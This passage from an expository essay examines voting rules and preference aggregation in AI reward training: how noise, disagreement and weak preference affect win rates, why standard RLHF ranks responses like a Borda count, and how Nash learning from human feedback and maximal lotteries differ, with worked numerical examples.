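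With three options and a symmetric distribution, the correct points are evenly spaced, so the rule is Borda. With more options, the spacing depends on the distribution. For seven options and normally distributed utilities, the top four places should get about 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0 points on a scale from −1 to 1, while Borda gives them 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

In a large town with the same proportions as the five-voter election, 60 per cent rank a, b, c and 40 per cent rank b, c, a. If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, a first place is worth 0.75 on average, a second place 0.5 and a third place 0.25. Average utility is then 0.55 for a, the Condorcet winner, and 0.60 for b, the Borda winner, so Borda gives the better result. But if first, second and third places were worth 1, 0.2 and 0, average utility would be 0.60 for a and 0.52 for b, and a would be the better choice. Pivato says that the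 shape of the utility distribution is an empirical question.

Pivato also identifies when the Condorcet winner has the highest average utility. Between any two options, a majority favours the one with the higher average utility exactly when the mean and median of voters' utility differences have the same sign. If this is true of every pair, the option with the highest average utility is the Condorcet winner. That is very likely in a large population if each voter's utilities come from the same multivariate normal distribution, because the mean and median of each difference are then equal. The condition fails in the electorate with the intense minority, where the mean difference between a and any other option is 0.12 in favour of a, but the median is 0.1 against it.

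Pivato's results for scoring rules assume that ballots match the voters' true rankings, but the result for Borda with three options also holds under Mallows or Bradley–Terry noise, because neither changes Borda's order of the options in a large electorate that meets Pivato's assumptions. With a symmetric distribution, the gap between a voter's first and second choices follows the same distribution as the gap between her second and third. Under Bradley–Terry noise, her second choice therefore loses to her first as often, on average, as it beats her third, so its average win rate stays at one half.

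Borda can thus have unbounded distortion under Mallows noise and still choose well in almost every large electorate of the kind Pivato describes. Which result matters more to a council depends on whether an option's supporters care more than its opponents.

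## Can feedback data separate noise, disagreement and weak preference?

Very different electorates can produce the same win rate, so ballots often fail to show whether an option's supporters care more than its opponents. Suppose three towns each choose between a library and a park, and the library's win rate is 50 per cent in all three. In the indifferent town, nobody minds which is built, so residents vote at random. In the divided town, half the residents firmly want the library and half the park. In the confused town, everybody wants the library, but the ballot paper is so unclear that residents tick a box at random.

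A bigger survey would not help if each resident still answered only once. In every town, each answer is equally likely to be the library or the park, and is independent of the other residents' answers. The three surveys therefore follow the same probability distribution, and no statistical test can distinguish them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast between an indifferent and a divided population to explain what AI developers cannot learn from one comparison per annotator.

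Asking people about many different pairs may not help either. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows this with populations made up of two opposed halves. Suppose AI responses differ only in length and formality. In one population, half the annotators want long responses, half want short ones, and nobody cares about formality. In another, the split is over formality and nobody cares about length. If each annotator makes one comparison, every response wins half its comparisons in both populations. A developer who wants to avoid responses that half the annotators dislike could not tell whether to aim for a medium length or a medium level of formality.

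### Which rules need more than win rates?

Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries use only win rates, and random dictatorship uses only first-choice shares. A council can apply any of these rules without knowing why the ballots differ, but then it cannot tell how good the result is. A park that wins by a handful of votes does no harm in the indifferent town, but nobody wants it in the confused town.

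To check a result for Pareto efficiency, the council must know whether anyone truly prefers the rejected option. If the council knew that voters reversed exactly one answer in five, a win rate of 80 per cent for the library would prove that every voter truly prefers it. But the council cannot learn the error rate from one answer per voter.

Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, also depends on who holds which view. In Halpern and colleagues' example, one AI response gives every annotator a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. Average utility is 2 for both, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response, whose geometric mean is 2, compared with 1.73 for the second. The win rate is 50 per cent, as it would be if everyone valued both responses at 2.

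Protecting minorities raises a similar problem. Suppose a town makes two decisions by majority vote, and each vote splits 60 to 40. The share of residents who lose both votes could be anything from zero to 40 per cent. If the council asks each resident about only one decision, it cannot find out what that share is.

Feedback data is generally not enough to determine even average utility, as the earlier example of an electorate with an intense minority showed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that developers cannot learn average reward from anonymous preferences.

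### Asking each person more than once

The simplest remedy is to ask each resident the question twice. A resident's two answers always match in the divided town, but match only half the time in the indifferent and confused towns. Repetition therefore detects disagreement, but it cannot separate noise from weak preference. Noise can also look like disagreement, because the confused town would appear divided if residents misread the ballot the same way both times.

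A repeat also gives only a partial picture of the disagreement. Let p be a resident's probability of choosing the library, w the average of p across the town, and M the share of residents whose two answers match. If the two answers are independent, the variance of p is

(M − w² − (1 − w)²) / 2.

With w = 0.5 and M = 0.68, the variance is 0.09. This fits a town where half the residents choose the library 80 per cent of the time and the other half choose it 20 per cent of the time. It also fits a town where 18 per cent of residents always choose the library, 18 per cent always choose the park and the rest toss a coin. A third answer from each resident would not distinguish the towns, because all three answers would match 52 per cent of the time in both. With a fourth, all four answers would match 41 per cent of the time in the first town and 44 per cent in the second.

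Asking a voter different questions can reveal more than repeating the same one. Ge and colleagues represent each option as a list of d features, and each voter as an arrow whose coordinates show how much the voter likes each feature. A voter's utility for an option is the sum of each feature times its coordinate. They assume that every voter's arrow has length 1 and that a council can find a pair of options that differ in any direction it chooses.

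Under these assumptions, one comparison per voter is enough to find average utility. Each question is also an arrow, the difference between two options' features, and a voter says yes if it is less than 90 degrees from her own arrow. If a council asked one voter about every direction, the questions she accepted would average to an arrow pointing the same way as hers. The council can therefore estimate the average voter's arrow, up to a known constant, by asking each voter one random question and averaging the accepted ones. The number of voters needed grows in proportion to d. The method also works under Bradley–Terry noise, with a different constant.

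This is consistent with the finding that win rates do not determine average utility. Arrows of equal length mean that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, which rules out an intense minority. Without noise, a voter would give the same answers if their arrow were ten times as long, and the method would give them the same weight.

Two comparisons per voter also reveal the disagreement. If annotators are split over length, those who choose the longer response in one comparison will tend to do so in another, while their answers about formality will be unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two comparisons per voter identify the entire distribution of voters. One comparison per voter is enough to find the average of the voters' coordinates or of their cubes, but not of their squares. Two answers from each voter are enough to estimate the average square,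 because a square is the coordinate multiplied by itself. The same method works for higher even powers, and these averages together determine the distribution.

Even what can be identified in principle may take an impractical amount of data to estimate. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for estimating averages of fourth powers requires a number of voters that grows as d², where d is the number of features, if each voter answers four questions, but as roughly d¹⁴ if each answers two. With 100 features, d¹⁴ is around 10²⁸. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer voters.

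Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis reached similar conclusions for annotators with Bradley–Terry noise, finding that one comparison from each annotator cannot identify the mix of preferences, but two can under mild conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this work as a case for richer feedback, such as judgements on three responses at a time. It also describes a training method that infers each annotator's hidden group while training a separate model for each group.

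A single graded question can replace the two comparisons. Ge and colleagues ask only whether a voter *strongly* prefers one option, meaning that the utility gap exceeds a threshold. For almost every threshold, the answers identify the whole distribution. However, all voters must use the same threshold, because a voter who says "strongly" at a smaller gap would appear to care more than she does.

### Choosing the best of three

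In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) ask people to pick their favourite of three options. In their model, utilities are normally distributed and can be correlated across options, so people who like one park plan, for example, may tend to like another.

Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations. Suppose a library and two park plans all have the same average utility and variance. People then split evenly between any two of them, whatever the correlations. But if the three utilities are independent, a third of people like each option best. If the two parks' utilities have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the library's, 45 per cent of people like the library best and 27.5 per cent like each park best.

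Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations, apart from changes that could never affect a choice. For three options, they draw the possible utilities on a plane. Three lines mark ties between pairs and divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. Pairwise shares determine how far each line is from the centre of the distribution. The share of people in the wedges then determines the angles between the lines, and so the correlations. For longer lists, the proof combines the results for overlapping groups of three.

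In the model, utilities could vary between people or with each person's mood. If each person answers once, a population with fixed but different tastes produces the same data as one in which everyone's taste changes from day to day. Doubling all the utilities does not change any choice, so this method cannot measure how much people care. It can show which options appeal to people at the same time, which a developer could use to predict one choice from another.

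### Timing the answers

People often take longer over close decisions. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from one anonymous answer per person. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. As a voter considers x and y, her evidence at time t is

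W(t) = v · t + B(t),

where v is the gap in utility and B(t) is random noise that builds up over time. She chooses x if W reaches a threshold b, and y if it reaches −b. A higher b means that she is more cautious. The probability that she chooses x is

1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry curve with β = 2b. In this model, steadiness is caution.

Their formulas give an average decision time of (b/v) · tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Two voters can therefore be equally inconsistent but take very different amounts of time to decide.

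| Voter | Utility gap v | Threshold b | Chooses the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, clear preference | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.2 |
| Careful, weak preference | 0.2 | 2.5 | 73% | 5.8 |
| Careful, clear preference | 1 | 2.5 | 99% | 2.5 |

Response times could also reveal a minority with strong preferences that win rates don't show. In the earlier electorate, where a fifth of voters care intensely about option a but every pair splits evenly, the drift-diffusion model implies that answers in favour of a would average 4.7 units of time and answers against it 6.1.

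To estimate average utility, Echenique and colleagues give each answer a weight that depends on its speed. The weight is positive if the voter chooses x and negative if she chooses y. When the threshold b is 1.25, an answer of x has a weight of 1.70 after half a unit of time, 0.47 after one unit and 0.04 after two. They prove that only one smooth weighting makes a voter's expected weight equal her utility gap between x and y, whatever the gap is. The average weight therefore estimates the average gap. The threshold need not be known in advance, because very fast answers become rarer as it rises. With enough data, the method finds the best option, so its distortion is 1.

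They tested it on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment today and ten dollars later. They aimed to recover the group's average trade-off between money and delay from a sample of anonymous choices. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match to the target, the estimate from 5,000 choices scored about 0.998, compared with about 0.994 for a method that ignored response times. The gain is small because the simpler method was already close. The choices were much simpler than comparisons of AI responses, and standard datasets of those comparisons do not record response times.

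The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. Echenique and colleagues show that if thresholds vary, their estimate settles on the lowest one. If a few hasty voters had a threshold of 0.5 and everyone else 2.5, the method would give almost no weight to any answer that took longer than half a unit, so it would nearly ignore the careful voters. Developers could estimate separate thresholds for groups they can identify, such as users of different interfaces. Response times also include reading time, which is longer for long AI responses. The researchers can correct for a fixed delay, but they leave delays that vary at random to future work.

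Timing cannot separate every kind of noise from weak preference, even if the model is right. Suppose unfamiliar wording makes a voter's evidence five times as noisy, and she raises her threshold fivefold in response. Dividing the utility gap, the noise and the threshold by five gives the original model with a fifth of the gap. A confused voter with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 12.5 therefore behaves exactly like the careful voter in the table with a gap of 0.2.

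### Does a steadier voter care more?

Some economists have treated the ability to tell options apart as a measure of utility. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz built a rule on a similar idea in 1952. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of preference levels, and they gave each step between adjacent levels the same value for everyone. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa later derived a rule of this kind from axioms. It divides each person's utility by that person's just-noticeable difference, then adds the results.

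Psychologists often define this as the difference that a person judges correctly 75 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry noise it is

ln 3 / β ≈ 1.1 / β.

Dividing utility by the size of a noticeable step, 1.1/β, is the same as multiplying it by β/1.1. Suppose Anna and Ben both have a utility of 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst, but Anna has a β of 10 and Ben a β of 5. Anna's best and worst options are then about nine noticeable steps apart, and Ben's are between four and five. Anna therefore counts twice as much as Ben, as she does when a council averages log-odds.

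This approach is attractive because it makes utilities comparable between people using only their behaviour, without asking anyone to state how much they care. Echenique and colleagues cite a 1977 result by d'Aspremont and Gevers that traces Arrow's theorem to the assumption that utilities are not comparable. Counting noticeable steps avoids that assumption. It also gives a sensible answer when everyone is equally attentive. In that case, a resident who chooses the library 99 per cent of the time probably cares more than one who chooses it 55 per cent of the time, so the council has some reason to give the first resident's preference more weight.

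*Aggregation of Random Expected Utility Preferences in a Large Society* offers a more general argument for adding up noisy utilities. It requires that if every individual chooses two items from a menu equally often, society does too. Society's random utility must then be a weighted average of the individuals' random utilities. Intriligator's rule instead averages choice probabilities. If individuals' errors are independent and no one has a large weight, most of the noise cancels out in the average utility, so society would choose more consistently than its members do. But the condition does not require steadier people to have larger weights.

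There are good reasons to think they should not. A tired annotator may answer less consistently than she did in the morning, although she cares just as much. Someone who votes in a second language may lose influence because of the wording. A wine expert can distinguish more wines than a casual drinker, but a good bottle does not necessarily matter more to the expert. Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment suggested that consistency also depends on how easy the options are to compare.

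If steadiness counted as intensity, voters could also gain influence by always giving the same answer, even if their preference was weak. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic variables barely predicted consistency. This offers some reassurance that the rule would not systematically penalise particular groups, but the evidence comes from a single study of annotators.

### One β for everyone

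Many models avoid this argument by giving all voters the same β. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person answered each comparison many times, a developer could recover that person's utilities, up to a constant added to all of them. This works only if β is known, because the answers depend only on the product of β and the utility gap.

Suppose the product of β and the gap is 5 for the 40 per cent of residents who prefer the library and 2.5 for the 60 per cent who prefer the park. If everyone has a β of 5, the library's supporters have a gap of 1 and the park's supporters a gap of 0.5, so the library is better on average by 0.1. But if the park's supporters have a β of only 2.5, everyone's gap is 1, and the park is better by 0.2. Both descriptions give every resident the same choice probabilities, so we couldn't tell them apart however many times residents answered.

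A developer who assumes a single β therefore gives steadier people more weight, perhaps without noticing. Ge and colleagues' assumption that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength reverses the result here. If the library and the park are the only options, every resident has an equally large gap between them, so the park wins.

Response times could help to separate weak preference from lower caution, but not always from confusion. In the drift-diffusion model, the park's supporters would take 4.2 units of time on average if they cared half as much as the library's supporters, but only 1.1 if they cared equally and were less cautious. They could also take 4.2 units if they cared equally but found the wording confusing, and the council would then still not know which option to build.

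## What voting rule does standard reward training apply?

Developers who train AI with RLHF seldom try to separate noise, disagreement and weak preference. They usually fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons, as if one person had made them all. This amounts to combining people's preferences with a voting rule close to the Borda count.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A developer gives an AI model a prompt, samples two responses and asks an annotator which is better. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Training adjusts the scores r to make this sum as small as possible:

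Σ −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, so the developer is looking for the scores that make the recorded answers most likely.

The developer then trains the AI to produce responses with high scores, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training. If training reaches the best possible trade-off, then

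π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/λ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that skips the separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues prove that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their setting, so their results apply to both.

Human comparisons are now only one of several influences on leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes training after the initial stage as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. Paid workers still help through "preference selection", according to the same document. OpenAI lists public, partnership, synthetic and human-generated text among the training data for GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview, it attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the initial training data to grading during reinforcement learning. These descriptions do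 not show how much weight human comparisons carry.

We still have to decide how to combine comparisons when they come from written principles instead of people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter.

### The fitted reward ranks by Borda score

If all annotators have the same utilities and the same steadiness β, then with enough data the standard fit recovers those utilities, multiplied by β and shifted by the same constant. If annotators disagree, the fit still produces one set of scores, which Gölz and colleagues describe as the utilities of a "mythical user".

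To see which responses this user favours, suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any score. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z for a comparison. When y beats z, a small increase in r(y) raises the log-likelihood of that answer at a rate of 1 − σ(r(y) − r(z)). When y loses, the same increase lowers it at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Weighting the two cases by how often they happen gives

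P(y over z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the best fit, these terms must cancel out across all the responses z that y might face, so

Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) · P(y over z).

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, its average win rate against a randomly drawn response, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. Ranking responses by reward is therefore the same as ranking them by Borda score.

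Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in 2023, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of their proof.

### Sampling can decide the winner

Voters in an election usually all see the same list of options, but in reward training the developer's sampling method determines which responses annotators compare and how often. Suppose annotators prefer response a to b 60 per cent of the time, a to c 55 per cent and b to c 90 per cent. Response a is then the Condorcet winner.

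If the developer draws all three equally often, the Borda scores are

- a: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.55
- b: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- c: (0.45 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.35

so b gets the highest reward. If the developer instead draws a and b 45 per cent of the time each and c only 10 per cent, the scores are 0.55 for a, 0.495 for b and 0.30 for c, and a gets the highest reward. No annotator has changed an answer. Response b owes its lead to its easy wins over c, so it leads only if c makes up more than about 22 per cent of the draws.

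| Comparison | Actual win rate | Fitted, equal sampling | Fitted, c drawn 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| a over c | 55% | 70% | 75% |
| b over c | 90% | 75% | 70% |

Under equal sampling, the reward model wrongly predicts that most people prefer b to a. More data would not correct this error, because the fit matches only each response's average win rate, and no single set of scores can match all three pairs.

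Near-duplicate responses have the same effect as uneven sampling. Starting from equal sampling, suppose the AI generates two paraphrases of b, making five responses in total, and annotators are indifferent between the three versions of b. Response a's score rises to 0.57 because it is now compared with b's versions more often, while b's score falls to 0.56, so b loses its lead.

Language models produce many paraphrases, so this problem is more pressing for reward training than for most elections. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and proposes a weighted version. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closest to it, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If a and c each cover a third of the space and the three versions of b together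 cover the remaining third, b returns to first place with a score of 0.60. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. The weights depend on a measure of similarity, and Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide when two responses count as close.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

When several annotators judge the same pair, a developer can keep only the majority's answer, which treats the minority's answers as noise. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems do this. With a large enough panel, every pairwise win rate becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate is the share of majority contests it wins. Under equal sampling, the fitted reward therefore ranks responses by the Copeland rule. In the example, a wins both its contests and moves ahead of b.

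When labels are this clear-cut and a always beats b, the fit keeps improving as the gap between their scores grows. Developers can keep the scores finite by adding a small penalty on the square of each score. Under equal sampling, the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side of the equation above, which still increases with r(y), so the order does not change.

Small panels fall between the two rules, because the majority of a few randomly chosen annotators is noisy. With three annotators per pair, response a wins the majority label against b 65 per cent of the time and against c 57 per cent, while b wins against c 97 per cent. Response b still has the higher average win rate with panels of three or five, but response a overtakes it with panels of seven. A developer who hires more annotators per pair to reduce noise may therefore change the voting rule unintentionally.

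### What label flips do

Constant-flip noise preserves the Borda order, and therefore the order of the rewards, but it shrinks the gaps between the rewards. In the example with equal sampling, flipping 20 per cent of answers reduces b's lead over a from 0.22 to 0.12 and its lead over c from 1.08 to 0.62.

Smaller gaps mean the trained AI moves less. Suppose the starting model produces each response a third of the time, and λ is 0.2.

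| Response | Before training | After training, no flips | After training, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 33% | 25% | 34% |
| b | 33% | 74% | 63% |
| c | 33% | 0.3% | 3% |

A developer could reduce λ to compensate, but no single adjustment undoes the flips exactly, because they shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. With only two responses, a win rate of 60 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.41, which flips reduce to 0.24. A win rate of 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.6, which flips reduce to 1.35. Flips therefore weaken the reward model's penalties for very bad responses the most.

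*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested uniform flips on methods related to DPO and found that the trained models won fewer comparisons as the flip rate rose. It also tested flips concentrated on pairs of similar quality, which the paper describes as more realistic. When the flip rate varies between pairs, even the order of the rewards can change, as it can for Borda.

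Some researchers try to correct for the flips. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) treats reward fitting as classification with unreliable labels, which allows loss functions other than the usual one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates each comparison's flip probability from its features and adjusts the loss to match. With enough data, the adjusted loss leads to the same model as clean answers would. But the guarantee that the estimates converge quickly assumes that the reward model, or the AI itself, already predicts the clean preferences accurately.

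These corrections also require the developer to know that a reversed answer is an error. If 40 per cent of annotators truly prefer b to a, a method that treats some of their answers as errors will exaggerate the majority for a.

### When the AI must stay close to its starting model

Without a limit on how far the AI can move from its starting policy, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, so it has the same distortion as Borda, at most 2K. With a limit, the AI may be unable to reach the Borda winner and have to choose among lower-ranked responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially in β.

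Their construction has three responses. The following version uses a steadiness of 5.

| Response | Utility for 97% of people | Utility for the other 3% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |

Response a beats c 3.2 per cent of the time, mostly because of noise, and b beats c 3.6 per cent of the time, mostly because of the minority. Response a beats b 71 per cent of the time. But if the developer draws c about 150 times as often as either a or b, only about one comparison in 300 is between a and b, so their rewards depend almost entirely on how they do against c. Response b therefore gets a slightly higher reward than a.

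This would do no harm if the AI could switch to c, which has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c and otherwise produces a and b equally often. A limit of ln 2 on the KL divergence lets the AI move all its probability from a to b, but not raise the probability of c to a useful level. RLHF therefore moves the AI towards b, and average utility is about 0.03 when it could have been 0.194.

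The loss here is a factor of more than six. In general, the majority's utility for a is 1/β, while the minority can shrink roughly in proportion to e^(−β), because steadier voters choose a over c by accident less often. At β = 10, a minority of 0.03 per cent is enough, and the loss exceeds a factor of 300. NLHF, the alternative based on maximal lotteries, never loses more than a factor of K, which is 5 at β = 10.

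Developers normally use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, but Gölz and colleagues show that every result of one method is also a result of the other for some setting. Their example relies on a large mismatch between the comparisons, which c dominates, and the starting model's output, where c hardly appears. They leave open how much RLHF can lose when the comparisons come from the starting model.

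The loss has no upper limit if the developer chooses which pairs to compare instead of drawing the two responses independently. Gölz and colleagues prove this for every β, and a small example shows how. Everyone values response a at 0.1 and b at 0. Half the annotators value c at 0.5 and d at 1, while the other half value both at 0. Suppose the steadiness is 5 and the developer compares only a with c, c with d, and b with d.

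Response a beats c 37 per cent of the time, c beats d 29 per cent and b beats d 25 per cent. The scores that match these win rates put a 1.43 below d and b only 1.08 below d, so b gets the higher reward even though it is worth nothing to anyone. This error arises because the fit adds the log-odds of a against c to those of c against d, which works for one person but not for a mixed group. The fit predicts that a would beat d 19 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 32 per cent. If the starting model produces almost only a and b, RLHF can move it to b. Adding a few comparisons between the other pairs would barely change the result.

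### Rejecting what everyone prefers

Every annotator in that example truly prefers a to b, yet b gets the higher reward. This cannot happen when the developer draws responses independently and can give each one any score, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. But real reward models must score responses that were not in their training data, so they calculate scores from features that many responses share. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator.

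Hollender and Kraiczy explain why using an example with a single voter. Each response has two features, accuracy and warmth, and the voter's utility is warmth plus 0.1 times accuracy.

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Voter's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The voter ranks a first, c second and b last. The reward model gives each of the two features a weight, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others almost entirely in accuracy. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on accuracy, which gives c a lower score than b. Getting that pair wrong barely worsens the fit, because b and c are so similar.

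Real reward models need not have such a limit on their weights, but disagreement among voters can create one. If some voters prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, a large gap between the scores in either direction leads to a high loss. Training therefore keeps the weights small and uses them on the comparisons that affect the loss most.

A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They arrange the responses so that only one polynomial of that degree gives the best possible scores to all but one of them. That polynomial ranks the remaining response below one that every voter considers worse. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded weights. They choose the responses after they know the network's size, so any given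 network might still be large enough for the data it is used on.

Changing the data can restore unanimity when the reward model is a weighted sum of features. Hollender and Kraiczy show this in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the reward model can contradict majority preferences that form a consistent ranking.

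More features can also expose disagreements that no score can represent. Dong and colleagues consider three responses in a cycle, where each beats the next two-thirds of the time. Their Borda scores are equal, so under equal sampling even a reward model that can distinguish all three gives them equal scores and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi and AI responses, the total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

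### Leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard later renamed LMArena, has ranked AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to visitors' comparisons. Gölz and colleagues point out that their results for RLHF without a limit therefore also apply to its rankings. When β is large, the top model could give users only about 1/β of the average utility that another listed model would.

That bound assumes that Chatbot Arena draws the two models independently. Gölz and colleagues note that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that the loss has no upper limit for some ways of choosing pairs. These results describe worst cases and don't estimate how wrong the actual ranking is. Gölz and colleagues suggest testing whether Copeland or maximal lotteries would be more accurate and less sensitive to the choice of pairs.

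Like any Borda ranking, a leaderboard fitted this way can also depend on which other models enter. If a, b and c in the sampling example are AI models, a leads b until c joins. If the site then shows all three equally often, b takes first place.

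## What changes if AI is trained on a different rule?

A developer can drop the Borda-like rule of standard RLHF without collecting a new kind of data. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the same comparisons but never reduces them to one score per response. Other methods divide the AI's output among people with different views, or give different groups different responses. Most of these other methods require the developer to know more about who made each comparison.

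### Training towards a maximal lottery

NLHF needs an estimate of P(y over z), the win rate of response y over response z, for every pair of responses. The AI's policy, π, is its probability distribution over responses. The win rate of π over another policy π′ is the average of P(y over z) when π produces y and π′ produces z. NLHF looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π over π′) ].

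For one prompt and a fixed list of responses, the solution to the game is a maximal lottery. A language model has far too many possible responses for a developer to solve the game directly. As Halpern and colleagues explain, training instead approaches the solution by self-play, in which the AI's responses compete against those from versions of itself. If the AI always switched to the best reply to its latest version, a majority cycle would make it cycle through the same responses without settling, so training has to average over versions or damp the oscillation.

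Developers usually add a KL penalty of size λ for moving away from the starting model π₀, as they do in RLHF. The solution then satisfies

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(P(y over π)/λ),

where P(y over π) is the win rate of y against the AI's own output. RLHF has the same formula with a fixed reward in place of this win rate.

RLHF and NLHF give different results in the earlier example, where response a beats b 60 per cent of the time and c 55 per cent, while b beats c 90 per cent. With equal sampling, RLHF moved the AI to b. If the starting model produces each response equally often and λ is 0.05, a model trained with NLHF produces response a 77 per cent of the time and b 18 per cent. With enough data, comparing c more or less often would not change these percentages, because each win rate enters the NLHF formula separately.

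Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF keeps its distortion bound of K when there is a limit on how far the AI may move from its starting model. The limit need not use KL divergence, as long as the set of permitted policies is closed and contains all mixtures of its members. The earlier proof for maximal lotteries still applies because the permitted opponents include the permitted policy with the highest average utility.

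In the example where RLHF achieved an average utility of about 0.03 out of a possible 0.194, a beat b 71 per cent of the time, so NLHF would choose a. If the developer penalises movement away from the starting model instead of limiting it, the guarantee compares the NLHF policy only with policies that move no further than it does. A very large penalty makes the guarantee easy to meet, because the NLHF policy hardly moves and is compared only with others that hardly move.

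The guarantee also requires a lot of data when the list of responses is long. If a developer draws all responses equally often, a list ten times as long requires roughly 100 times as many annotators to keep the same allowance for sampling error. The theory treats each prompt separately, whereas a real developer has few comparisons per prompt and must generalise from similar prompts.

### Testing the lottery on colours

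*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that any AI trained on comparisons already applies a voting rule with random outcomes, so developers should choose that rule for its properties. It favours maximal lotteries because they follow majorities and handle cycles without picking an arbitrary winner.

The paper tests this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that had to name a favourite colour. Each training set contained 2,048 comparisons by simulated people. One population matched the proportions of the five-voter election, with three in five people ranking blue first, red second and green third, and the rest ranking red first, green second and blue third. After RLHF, the model answered red almost every time, which matches the Borda result. After training with a self-play method, it answered blue, the majority's favourite. When green was removed, it answered blue under both methods.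 When preferences formed a cycle, the model trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green, even though green had no more support than the others.

These simulated people never made mistakes. If their answers had contained Mallows noise that swapped neighbouring colours one time in three, red would have beaten blue in 50.5 per cent of comparisons, and with enough data NLHF would also have chosen red. Sampling error was not a problem either, because blue's majority over red was 60 per cent and each pair had nearly 700 comparisons. If that majority had been 51 per cent, a sample of that size would have put red ahead about 30 per cent of the time.

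Noise from annotators who are indifferent between two responses does no harm if they choose at random, because they add equally to both sides and leave the margin unchanged. *Jackpot!* proves that NLHF then still reaches the maximal lottery. Indifferent people may favor whichever response they see first, so the developer should shuffle the order.

### One user, one answer

A user who asks the colour model a question once sees one colour and can't tell that a lottery chose it. In the cycle, whichever colour the model names, two-thirds of people would prefer a particular other colour. The lottery's guarantee applies to the average over many answers. A developer who always served a single colour would lose that guarantee, because two-thirds of people would still prefer one of the others.

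Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from a mixture of policies preserves diversity over repeated use, which can be valuable in creative work. It is harder to defend for medical questions, where two patients with the same symptoms could get conflicting advice. Randomness is also an unreliable sign of disagreement. Without a penalty, all users get the same response if 51 per cent of people prefer it to every other, while a cycle in majority preferences leads to random answers.

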